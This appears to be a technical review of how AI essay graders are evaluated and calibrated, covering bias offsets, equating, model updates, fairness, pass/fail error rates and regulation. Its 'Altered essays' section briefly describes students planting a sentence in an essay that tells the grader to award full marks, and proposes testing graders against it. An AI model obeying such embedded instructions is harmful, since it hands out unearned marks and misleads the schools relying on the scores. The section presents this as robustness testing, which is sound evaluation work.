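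| Essays | Trait | Average bias | Essays needed to detect it, in two parts of the set | 95% margin of an offset from 30 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Grammar | −1.04 | 5 and 5 | ±0.22 |
| ELLIPSE | Cohesion | −0.12 | 70 and 85 | ±0.20 |
| DREsS | Language | −0.50 | 10 and 20 | ±0.25 |
| DREsS | Organisation | −0.24 | 25 and 525 | ±0.33 |
| DREsS | Content | +0.18 | 95 and 100 | ±0.34 |

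For grammar, the bias is nearly five times the margin, so 30 anchors are plenty. For content, the margin is almost twice the bias, and an offset estimated from 30 essays would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of shifting scores in the wrong direction. The higher-order traits need more anchors mainly because their bias is small, so there is also less to gain from correcting it. A sensible rule is to apply an offset only when it is clearly larger than its margin.

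Kucia and colleagues recommend correcting bias in this way before considering large-scale fine-tuning, though they did not test the corrected scores on new essays.

### Whole-number scores

Remapping works badly when the grader uses only a few different scores. If the grader gives half the essays a 3, they all get the same corrected score, however different they are.

Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays from their ASAP 2.0 set of 1,000 to set five cut-points, the boundaries that divide a grader's output into the six permitted scores. They moved the boundaries one at a time to maximise QWK on those 100 essays, then tested the result on the other 900. They repeated the process with 40 random splits.

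| Method | QWK | Human 5s and 6s given the right score | Essays wrong by two points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncorrected | 0.575 | 9% | 6.6% |
| Best model with cut-points | 0.538 | 53% | 19.6% |
| Average of the three best models, with cut-points | 0.621 | 49% | 10.2% |
| Essay length alone, with cut-points | 0.688 | 58% | 6.1% |
| Average of three models plus length, with cut-points | 0.758 | 71% | 3.2% |

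With one model, the cut-points let it give top scores again, but large errors tripled and QWK fell. Averaging three models helped because it produces scores between whole numbers. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) similarly uses regression to combine the trait scores into one finely graded number, then matches that number to the human distribution.

The best method combines the average model score with essay length. In one trial, the fitted formula was −6.91 + 0.57 × (average model score) + 1.39 × (natural logarithm of the word count). A 610-word essay that all three models scored 3 got about 3.7, which fell in the band for a 4. The human score was 5. The combination reached a kappa of 0.716 with 25 anchors and 0.758 with 100. The second figure is close to the 0.745 that other researchers report between human raters on this collection.

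That result is less encouraging than it looks, because length alone beat every uncorrected open model. Rangel and Davalos treat length as a check on validity and advise against using it to grade essays when the score matters. A student who learns that length counts can raise their score by writing more. Length would probably help less with chart descriptions, where 150 words can be enough for full marks. It hardly correlates with human scores on ELLIPSE.

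They also fitted the formula on six questions and tested it on the seventh. The average QWK was 0.74, against 0.58 without correction, but the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one on a question about car-free cities, where students wrote the longest essays. A correction fitted on old questions should therefore not be used on a new one without a few fresh anchors.

These calibration results all come from text-only essays. The arithmetic is the same with images, but no constant or cut-point can correct for a misread chart, because that error affects only some questions.

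### Recalibrating after a model update

A correction applies only to the model version it was made for. When Sunkavalli compared successive versions on the same ENEM essays, totals fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 points from Amazon's Nova Lite to its successor. If a school had switched versions midway through a year, its students would have appeared to get much worse or much better.

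The remedy is to re-score the same anchor essays with the new version, which requires no new human scoring. Re-scoring 20 anchors would have caught four of the five version changes in the audit at least 86% of the time. Catching the smallest change, 19 points, would have required about 100 anchors. Fitting a separate offset for each version reduced the spurious drop between the two Sonnet versions to an average of 0.1 points.

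### Review by a second model

Anchor essays correct a grader's habits on average. A second model can instead look at each essay again, and Su and colleagues tested this on the image-based EssayJudge essays with their CAFES method:

1. One model reads the question, image, essay and rubrics and scores all ten traits.
2. GPT-4o reads the same material and writes a paragraph on the essay's strengths for each trait.
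3. GPT-4o then sees the first scores and the list of strengths, and either confirms the scores or returns new ones with brief reasons.

The average QWK over 11 models reportedly rose from 0.29 to 0.36, although the published trait values give a gain nearer 0.06. The table shows the change in QWK for the three commercial models and the average change over all 11.

| Trait | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | All 11 models |
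|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | +0.06 | +0.13 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Grammatical diversity | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| Grammatical accuracy | +0.01 | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Lexical accuracy | +0.08 | +0.07 | 0 | +0.06 |
| Punctuation accuracy | +0.01 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Coherence | +0.07 | 0 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Essay length | +0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Organisational structure | 0 | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
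| Justifying persuasiveness | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.11 | +0.02 |
| Argument clarity | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0 | +0.01 |

The two diversity traits improved the most. Argument clarity barely changed, and GPT-4o-mini lost 0.11 on justifying persuasiveness, one of its best traits before the review. The small open models account for much of the average gain. The smallest, with 2 billion parameters, rose from 0.05 to 0.15, while the commercial models gained 0.02 to 0.04.

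The list of strengths may correct the grader's judgment, or it may only raise scores. QWK fell when the researchers left out the list, which is consistent with the list only raising scores, since a reviewer without it may make strict scores stricter. The gains were also larger on most traits for questions with several images, where the first scores had been more conservative. The instructions for the third step describe the list as containing both positive and negative comments, but the second step asked only for positive ones. A reviewer told to expect both may raise the score when it finds only praise, regardless of the essay's quality.

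Raising scores can't fully explain the improvement, though. In EssayJudge, open models already tended to score too high, so raising their scores further should have made them worse, yet the weakest open models improved most. The review probably helped them because GPT-4o replaced poor scores with better ones. If so, the list of strengths may matter less than involving a stronger model.

A fairer test would compare the review with an offset fitted on 30 anchor essays. If the offset raised QWK on the diversity traits by as much, the review would be doing little more than adding a constant, and it needs two more requests per essay to a stronger model, each with the image attached. The test would also run the review with a list of weaknesses and with a balanced list. If QWK rose only with praise, the gain would come mostly from leniency.

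### Training on human scores

When a grader ranks essays differently from people, the main remedy left is to train it on human scores, since neither an offset nor stretching will help. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on EssayJudge in two stages. The first was ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to write the human raters' scores. After this stage, the model's average QWK over the ten traits was 0.492.

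A language model assigns a number to every word or symbol it could write next, and higher numbers mean stronger preferences. In the second stage, instead of having the model write a score, the researchers compared its numbers for the permitted scores, 0 to 5, and took the score with the highest number. They then trained the model to give the human score the highest number. This raised the average to 0.504. Adding a penalty for distant errors to ordinary fine-tuning, without this change, lowered the average to 0.472 and 0.481 at two settings.

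They also let the model decide how far to rely on the image. It scores each essay once from the text alone and once from the text and image, which gives two sets of six preferences, $z^{(t)}$ and $z^{(m)}$. A small network turns them into a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the final preferences are

$$z = \alpha\,z^{(m)} + (1-\alpha)\,z^{(t)}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.8, the image-based preferences count four times as much as the text-based ones. The weight can vary by essay and trait. With this weighting, the average reached 0.516.

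The total gain over ordinary fine-tuning is 0.024, which is small for a set of about a thousand essays. The researchers report relatively large differences between their five test groups on several traits, with both methods. Their random split could put the same question in both the training and the test data, so QWK could well be lower on a new question. Testing on questions left out of training would measure the difference.

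Training did not beat the other remedies either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the CAFES review and no training, also averaged 0.516. But training produces a small model that a school can run on its own computers, without sending students' essays to an outside company.

Argument clarity stayed at 0.25 after these steps, below the 0.41 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached in CAFES before any review. The postgraduates reached 0.72, which shows that the human scores on this trait follow a pattern that readers can learn. About 840 training essays may be too few for the grader to learn it, especially since the two experts disagreed most on this trait. Clarifying the rubric and rescoring the disputed essays looks more worthwhile than further training on the same scores.

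Far fewer essays can be enough when a model trains on the same question that it will score. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques*, started from a smaller language model built for scoring and trained it on text-only ASAP essays. With 32 scored essays, their method reached 91% of the QWK that the same base model achieved with about 1,000. It combines three steps:

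- A second round of training adjusts only newly added parameters, tries several weightings of the traits and keeps the version that works best.
- The model scores essays that no human has scored, and trains on the ones where its repeated predictions agree.
- A final linear correction, which they call score alignment, undoes compression.

Score alignment works like linear equating but uses the ends of the scale. It measures the model's average error on the weakest and strongest essays in a separate scored set, then shifts the lowest and highest new predictions by those amounts and rescales the predictions in between. Because the correction uses the lowest and highest predictions in the batch, an essay's corrected score depends slightly on which other essays are scored with it. Choi and colleagues found that this step helped even with the full training data, so a trained grader may still need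 calibrating.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for the better of several answers it tries, can raise agreement a little further. The usual version gives one reward for a whole set of trait scores, so a correct grammar score can earn a low reward because the content score was wrong. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring*, added a separate reward for each trait. On text-only ASAP essays, this raised the average QWK of a fine-tuned T5-large model from 0.709 to 0.726, compared with 0.718 for the usual version. The average for a second model, Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 0.699 to 0.707.

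The gains were uneven. T5-large improved by 0.033 on conventions but dropped by 0.010 on style. The method also had no statistically significant advantage over the simpler approach of training the model to produce one trait score at a time. When Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method one by one, the largest drop, 0.010, came from removing the question text and trait descriptions from the input. This was twice the drop from removing the separate reward for each trait.

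## Deciding what the scores may be used for

A grader can be useful for practice essays but unfit to decide who passes an exam. A student who disagrees with a practice score can ignore it, but a candidate who fails because of a wrong score may lose a place on a course. QWK summarises agreement over a whole set of essays, so it is a poor guide to either risk. Except where stated, the evidence here comes from text-only grading.

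| Use | What a wrong score does | What the use needs beyond QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Practice feedback | Sends the student to work on the wrong skill | Trait differences that are real, and correct comments |
| Second marker beside a person | Distorts the final mark or triggers an extra human reading | Similar severity, independent errors and a rule for large gaps |
| Ranking | Puts students in the wrong order | A high correlation, and the same severity on every question |
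| Pass or fail | Fails a student who should pass, or the reverse | Error rates at the pass mark, and human review |

### The testing industry's limits

The most widely used limits come from ETS, the organisation behind the TOEFL and GRE tests. Williamson, Xi and Breyer published them in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), for automated scoring that complements human scoring in high-stakes tests rather than replaces it. Agreement with human scores is only one of five kinds of evidence they ask for. The others are a good fit between the program and the purpose of the test, sensible relationships with independent measures, results that hold across tasks and test forms, and acceptable consequences for test-takers and subgroups.

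Casabianca and colleagues summarise the numerical limits that testing organisations took from the framework:

- The grader's QWK or correlation with the human scores is at least 0.70.
- Its QWK is less than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters.
- The standardised mean difference is below 0.15 in either direction.

The standardised mean difference is the gap between the two average scores divided by a standard deviation:

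$$\text{SMD} = \frac{m_g - m_h}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the human scores, or the pooled standard deviation of the human and grader scores. If $s$ is 0.8 points, the grader's average may differ from the human average by at most 0.12 points.

The threshold is 0.70 because a correlation of that size accounts for about half the variance in the human scores, though the choice of half is a convention. The limit on the mean difference is necessary because QWK is not very sensitive to moderate severity. A grader whose scores correlate at 0.80 with the human scores and have the same spread, but average half a standard deviation lower, still has a QWK of 0.71.

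The 0.70 minimum and the comparison with human raters can also give opposite results. In GCSE English, where the two examiners had a QWK of 0.65, a grader with 0.60 would fail the minimum but pass the comparison. In GCSE maths, where the examiners had a QWK of 0.84, a grader with 0.70 would pass the minimum but fail the comparison. Where good human data exist, the comparison with human raters should take priority.

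Few of the published graders for essays with images come close to these limits. In EssayJudge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't reach 0.70 on any trait, and it came within 0.10 of the postgraduates only on grammatical diversity. GPT-4o met both limits on seven of the ten traits, but later tests did not support that result. In the August 2026 audit of text-only graders, Sunkavalli found that only one of 12 had an average within 0.15 human standard deviations of the human average on the Brazilian essays, and none had a QWK above 0.38.

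A wider survey found similar results. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. It recorded a QWK for 38 of them, with values from 0.00 to 0.97. Most were above 0.30, and many were below 0.70. One study alone reported values from 0.03 to 0.59 for different combinations of model, prompt and essay set.

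Li and colleagues didn't calculate an average, because some researchers had reported only their best result and others a full range. They conclude that it is not yet clear from the evidence whether agreement is good enough for automated scoring. The review is also a poor guide to current models, since 32 of the studies used GPT-4 and 22 used GPT-3.5. Studies on standard collections such as ASAP tended to report higher agreement than studies of smaller classroom tasks, so agreement on a teacher's own students' essays will probably be lower than a published QWK. Only three of the studies looked at primary-school children, and 53 used essays in English.

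### Practice feedback

Practice is the lowest-stakes use of the scores, and ETS has long used its own scoring program for it without human raters. According to ETS, the program gives feedback in a school writing service and in practice versions of the TOEFL and GRE.

For this purpose a trait score has to show a student what to work on, so the differences between one student's trait scores matter more than their level. Differences are much less reliable than the scores they come from. If two trait scores have equal spread and unrelated errors, the reliability of the gap between them is

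$$\rho_D = \frac{\bar{\rho} - r}{1 - r}$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average reliability of the two scores and $r$ is the correlation between them. With a respectable reliability of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.70, $\rho_D$ is 0.33. Two thirds of the variation in the gaps between grammar and organisation scores would then be error, and a student with a 3 for one and a 4 for the other would learn very little from the difference. Averaging the gap over four essays raises its reliability to 0.67, provided the student's real strengths stay the same. A practice tool could therefore wait for several essays before it names a weakest trait.

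The comments need their own check, because a grader can give an accurate score for the wrong reasons. Tian and colleagues report that teachers and students readily accepted an AI grader's written feedback but were sceptical of its scores. They measured agreement only for the scores, so this acceptance isn't evidence that the comments were right. The simplest test is to have a teacher read a sample of comments and record whether the problem each one describes is really in the essay. For an essay about a chart, the teacher should also check every comment about the data against the image.

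There is some evidence on explanations from graders that read images. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* tested maps of the parts of each scanned answer that the model had attended to most when it produced the mark. When those parts were hidden and the model graded the answer again, the change in the mark did not differ statistically significantly from the change after hiding random parts. Four teachers also rated ten of the maps for qualities such as clarity and usefulness, and reached no consensus. A highlighted passage on a student's script may therefore have had little to do with the mark beside it.

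### A second marker beside a person

In this arrangement a person and a grader both score the essay, and the reported mark combines the two. The grader can be considerably worse than the person and still help. In the earlier example with a reliability of 0.70, one human rater's average squared error was 0.30. If the grader's average squared error is $M$ and its errors are unrelated to the human's, the average of the two scores has an error of

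$$\frac{0.30 + M}{4}$$

This is smaller than 0.30 when $M$ is below 0.90, so the average has a lower squared error than the human score alone as long as the grader's squared error is less than three times the human's.

A rough calculation from the audit shows where averaging an uncorrected grader's scores with a rater's would have helped. On ASAP questions 1 and 2, the best grader's squared error was about two and a half to three times a trained rater's, so averaging would have gained little. On question 8 the two errors were about the same, and averaging would have helped. On question 7 the grader's error was more than six times as large, and averaging would have made the marks worse. Most of the error on question 7 came from severity, though, since every grader Sunkavalli tested scored those essays about 2.9 points or more too low on a 12-point range. Correcting the severity first would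 probably make the grader useful there too.

Combined marking also needs a rule for large gaps between the human and machine scores. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) recommended that ETS's program contribute to TOEFL scores only when it came within 1.5 points of the human score on one type of task and within 1.0 on the other. In the usual design, another human rates the essay when the gap is bigger.

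An AI grader that is more severe than the human raters creates extra work if another person must read every essay on which the two scores differ by more than one point. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. About 21% of essays need the extra reading if the AI and the human are equally severe, and about 41% do if the AI is 0.8 points more severe.

The person has to score without seeing the AI grader's mark, just as the raters who build a human reference do. Otherwise, the person's errors and the grader's are no longer independent.

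### Ranking

A grader that is equally severe on every essay still puts them in the right order, so for ranking the correlation matters more than QWK. Correlations sound more impressive than the rankings they produce. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that the grader and the human put two randomly chosen essays in the same order is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

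Guessing would match the human's order for 50% of essay pairs. The 12 graders in the audit, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.56, would match it for about 66% to 69%. A correlation of 0.70 gives 75%, and 0.90 gives 86%. Some of the mismatches are the human's mistakes, but the grader can't be credited with those unless a second human has scored the same essays.

Severity matters again when students answer different questions. If a grader misreads one diagram and scores everyone who described it half a point too low, those students will rank below equally good students who wrote about a bar chart. A ranking should compare only students who answered the same question, or correct the scores with an offset for each question. Rankings also become unreliable if the model changes partway through the marking.

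One recent study bears on graders that look at images, although it did not use essays. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, had three models rate answers to questions about images from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with human ones on 5,717 items. To show how far a rating could be trusted, they used a method called conformal prediction. In its simplest form it works like this:

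1. Collect a set of items with both a model rating and a human rating.
2. Find the size of error that 90% of those ratings stay within.
3. Put that distance on either side of each new rating.

About 90% of the resulting intervals should contain the human rating. The researchers used a more elaborate version that uses the probability the model gives each possible rating. The best model's intervals were still 2.85 points wide on average, on a scale whose ends are four points apart. For one of the models, the width ranged from 2.08 points on judgments of photographic aesthetics to 3.50 on questions about infographics, which is nearly the whole scale.

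The models' correlations with the human ratings were only 0.30 to 0.46 overall, so it is generous to say that they can rank. But the intervals make the models look worse than they are, because each human rating came from one person. On image captions that several people had rated, the same model and method gave intervals 4.5 times narrower. Essays about charts are probably more like the infographics than the photographs, so anyone planning to report individual scores for these essays should calculate such intervals first.

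### Pass or fail

An average error doesn't show where on the scale the errors fall. For a pass/fail decision, only the essays near the pass mark, or pushed across it by an error, matter. Sunkavalli tested this on the Brazilian practice essays with a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, using Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper graders. The table gives errors as percentages of all the essays. The three corrections use 100 anchor essays.

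| Scores | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Mean offset | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Linear equating | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Equipercentile equating | 14% | 14% | 28% |

Raising every score by the offset greatly reduced wrongful fails but increased wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, and 26% of students would still get the wrong result. An institution can choose which error to reduce by moving the pass mark for the grader's scores, but it can't remove both.

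These percentages are specific to this test. Each essay has only one human score, so some of the errors counted against the AI are errors in the human scores. The sample was also spread more evenly across the human score range than a real group of candidates might be, and the percentages depend heavily on how many students are near the pass mark.

A check with trained raters suggests that noise in the human scores explains only part of the AI graders' errors. On ASAP question 1, Sunkavalli set the pass mark at 4 out of 6 and took one trained rater's decision as correct. The other trained rater wrongly failed 4% of the essays. Uncorrected AI graders wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of 66%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the AI graders is fit to make pass/fail decisions unassisted, even after calibration.

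Meeting the industry's 0.70 minimum doesn't guarantee safe decisions either. If both markers have the same mean and the pass mark is set there, the ranking formula above also gives the share of students they put on the same side of the pass mark. At a correlation of 0.70, they disagree on about one student in four. They disagree less when the pass mark is far from the mean, because fewer students score close to it.

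Human review of borderline essays is the usual safeguard, but it works only if the grader is accurate enough that few essays are borderline. After the best correction on the Brazilian essays, the typical error was 154 points. If the errors are roughly normal, a 90% interval extends about 250 points either side of each score. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, and the corrected scores were less spread out. With a pass mark near the average, reviewing every essay whose interval included the pass mark would mean reading nearly all of them.

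### Repeat runs and model updates

A student who submits the same essay twice expects the same score. Researchers measure this kind of consistency by comparing the variance between essays with the variance between repeated scores of one essay:

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}/k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of replies averaged for each essay. Nine of the audit's 12 graders reached the common minimum of 0.80 with one reply, and the other three reached it with two.

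Much of the variation came from the temperature setting, which controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses its next word. Sunkavalli had set it to 0.7. At a temperature of 0, the cheaper graders had values of 0.90 to 1.00 with a single reply, and one gave identical scores every time. No grader's average changed by more than 9 points out of 1,000, so the lower temperature made the scores steadier but did not correct the graders' severity.

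Across all graders, repeated scoring accounted for only 8% of the variance in scores, so averaging many replies could remove at most that much. Even with three replies per essay, the best grader's error was smaller than the gap between two trained raters on only one of the four ASAP questions.

Marks can also change in ways a student would notice even when the overall figure is good. In the study of handwritten exams, at least half the marks changed over five runs, though the typical variation was only 0.25 to 0.32 of a mark. That variation is small in a course average, but it is awkward if a student sees two different marks for the same work. Schools that publish individual marks should keep one score on record.

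Model updates are harder to control because the supplier decides when they happen. The drop of 133 points between two versions of Claude Sonnet followed a rise of 45 points at the previous update, so a school couldn't have predicted the direction from the last change. The drop was about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, and QWK fell by roughly 0.1 at the same update.

Sunkavalli's check with 20 re-scored essays works as follows:

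1. Score the 20 essays with the current version and save the scores.
2. When a new version arrives, score the same essays with it.
3. Subtract the old score from the new one for each essay.
4. Divide the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of 20.
5. If the result is above about 2.1 or below −2.1, treat the grader as changed and calibrate it again.

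In the audit, the differences had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points. With a standard deviation of 80 and 20 essays, the standard error is about 18 points, so a drop of 133 points is more than seven times as large and easy to detect. The check raised a false alarm 4% to 6% of the time. Monitoring QWK instead caught the same drop only 77% of the time with 20 essays, and QWK doesn't indicate whether the grader has become harsher or more lenient.

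The saved scores in step 1 matter because the old version may become unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 4 did partway through the audit. A supplier can also change a model without changing its name, so Sunkavalli scored 12 other essays at three points during the data collection to check for this. A school could do the same before each marking period. For image-based grading, the essays should include their images, since an update may change how the model reads a chart without changing how it judges grammar.

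### Fairness between groups of writers

A grader can meet every limit for the whole population and still score one group too low. Tian and colleagues cite ETS research from 2025 in which ChatGPT scored essays on a scale from 1 to 6. On average, it scored Asian American students 1.1 points lower than human raters did, and white, Black and Hispanic students 0.9 points lower.

The extra 0.2 points is small compared with the general severity, but it would remain after calibration. An offset of 0.9 would give three of the groups the right average and leave Asian American students 0.2 points too low. One overall offset can't fix a gap between groups, and a separate offset for each ethnic group would mean marking students differently because of their ethnicity.

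Comparing QWK between groups is a poor test of fairness because QWK depends on how spread out the scores are, which may differ between groups. The average error in each group, meaning the AI score minus the human score, is easier to interpret. Evaluators should calculate it separately for each trait, because a grader that is too harsh on missing articles ("a" and "the") could be unfair to speakers of some first languages on grammar but not on organisation.

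Small samples will miss such gaps between groups. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, an evaluator needs about 250 human-scored essays from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference in average error. Neither of the audit's essay collections records who the writers were, so Sunkavalli could not test for group differences. Without that information, even high agreement with human raters can't support a claim that the grader is fair.

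If the human raters undervalue one group's writing, a grader trained to match them will repeat the bias, and comparing its scores with theirs will show no gap. Having raters from different backgrounds score a sample of the essays with the names removed is a partial check.

### Altered essays

Students adapt their writing to the grader, so evaluators should also test a grader on deliberately worsened essays. The best-known tests of this kind predate language-model graders. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) took ASAP essays and changed 10% to 25% of each one. They repeated sentences, deleted passages, damaged the grammar, and added song lyrics, unrelated lines from Wikipedia or false statements. They then scored the altered essays with five programs.

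Changing up to a quarter of an essay with unrelated material, such as song lyrics, didn't lower the programs' scores, and on average it raised them. Two hundred people who rated both versions always scored the altered one lower, by about three to four points on a 10-point scale. All five programs were trained on human-scored essays, and the published ones had good reported QWK values. But the ordinary test essays contained no song lyrics, so good agreement on them couldn't show how the programs would score essays that did.

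A modern language model would probably detect song lyrics in an essay about computers. But it receives the essay in the same request as its instructions, which creates a weakness that the older programs lacked. A student can write a sentence that tells the grader to award full marks, and some models may follow it. Evaluators should test for this directly.

Essays about images allow more precise tests. An evaluator could take 30 good essays and make these changes one at a time:

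- Reverse one trend, so that passenger numbers fall where the chart shows a rise.
- Replace two correct figures with wrong ones.
- Attach the image from a different question.
- Repeat a paragraph in different words to add length.
- Add a sentence addressed to the grader.

Getting the trend and figures wrong should lower an essay's score for justifying persuasiveness but not its score for punctuation. Human raters should score the same altered essays, as they did for Kabra and colleagues, because how far the score should drop is a matter of judgment. A grader that fails the wrong-image test should not score persuasiveness in any exam.

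### Law and official practice

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems for evaluating learning outcomes as high-risk, including those whose results steer a student's learning. The wording is broad enough to cover some practice tools as well as exams. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, log its operation, and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision. One of its examples is software that checks a teacher's finished marks for departures from that teacher's usual pattern.

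The obligations were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education. Schools and exam bodies in the EU should check which date is in force before making plans.

Texas has one of the largest public systems for automated essay marking. Its school exams include an essay in every grade from 3 to 10, with separate scores for ideas and for conventions. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a scoring program marked all 3.2 million essays that spring, and people marked 29% of them again. The human mark replaced the program's whenever there was one. The agency sorted the essays as follows:

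1. Essays of eight words or fewer, and essays that mostly copied the reading passage, received a zero automatically.
2. About 10% of the essays went to human raters at random, so that the agency could measure agreement on a fair sample.
3. Essays with odd features, such as very unusual vocabulary, also went to people.
4. So did the essays on which the program was least likely to match a human score.

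For the last group, a separate statistical model estimates the chance of a match from patterns in the program's output. Two people scored each essay sent to human raters, and an expert resolved differences of more than one point.

The program learned from human-scored answers to the same question, and the agency's contractor retrained it during the exam period on that year's answers, so this arrangement is very different from sending an essay and a rubric to a general model. The agency then applied the ETS limits, plus one on exact agreement, and reported that every question met them on the random sample. It judged each essay mainly on the sum of the two traits, which could hide a weak result on one of them, but it also examined the traits separately and reported agreement for each group of students.

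Texas school districts that distrust the program's scores can ask for a new human score. The News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that about a third of the tests Dallas submitted went up. The district chose which tests to submit, so that share isn't the program's error rate. According to the same article, the agency says it uses a program because marking everything by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

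Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has automatically had people rescore essays when a student is one point short of the next performance level. House Bill 8, passed in 2025, requires such rescoring from the 2027–28 school year, when a new testing programme replaces the current exams. The rule protects students who just miss a level, but it doesn't help those whom the scoring program wrongly placed just above one or those whose essay scores were wrong by several points.

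ETS is more cautious with its own high-stakes tests. According to an undated ETS brochure, the program's scores are used together with human ratings on the GRE and TOEFL writing tasks, so a person reads every essay. This costs more than the Texas approach, in which people read only the essays whose scores are most likely to be wrong, but it protects better against errors.

### A checklist for a report on a grader

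A report should give the following for every trait it covers:

1. The intended use, and who can see, change or appeal against a score.
2. The exact model version, its settings, the full request, and whether the model received the images.
3. The number of essays, questions and images, and confirmation that nobody used the same essays to choose the prompt or fit a correction.
4. The number of human raters per essay, the rule for settling disagreements, and the human raters' agreement before anyone settled them.
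5. QWK with a confidence interval, the correlation, the mean and standard deviation of both sets of scores, and the table of human against grader scores.
6. The results before and after any correction, with the number of anchor essays.
7. For pass or fail decisions, the percentages wrongly failed and wrongly passed, next to the same figures for a second human.
8. The share of scores that change on a repeat run, and the date of the last check against saved essays.
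9. The average error for each group of writers, with the number of essays in each group.
10. The results on altered essays and swapped images.
11. The number of replies that the software couldn't read, and what happened to those essays.
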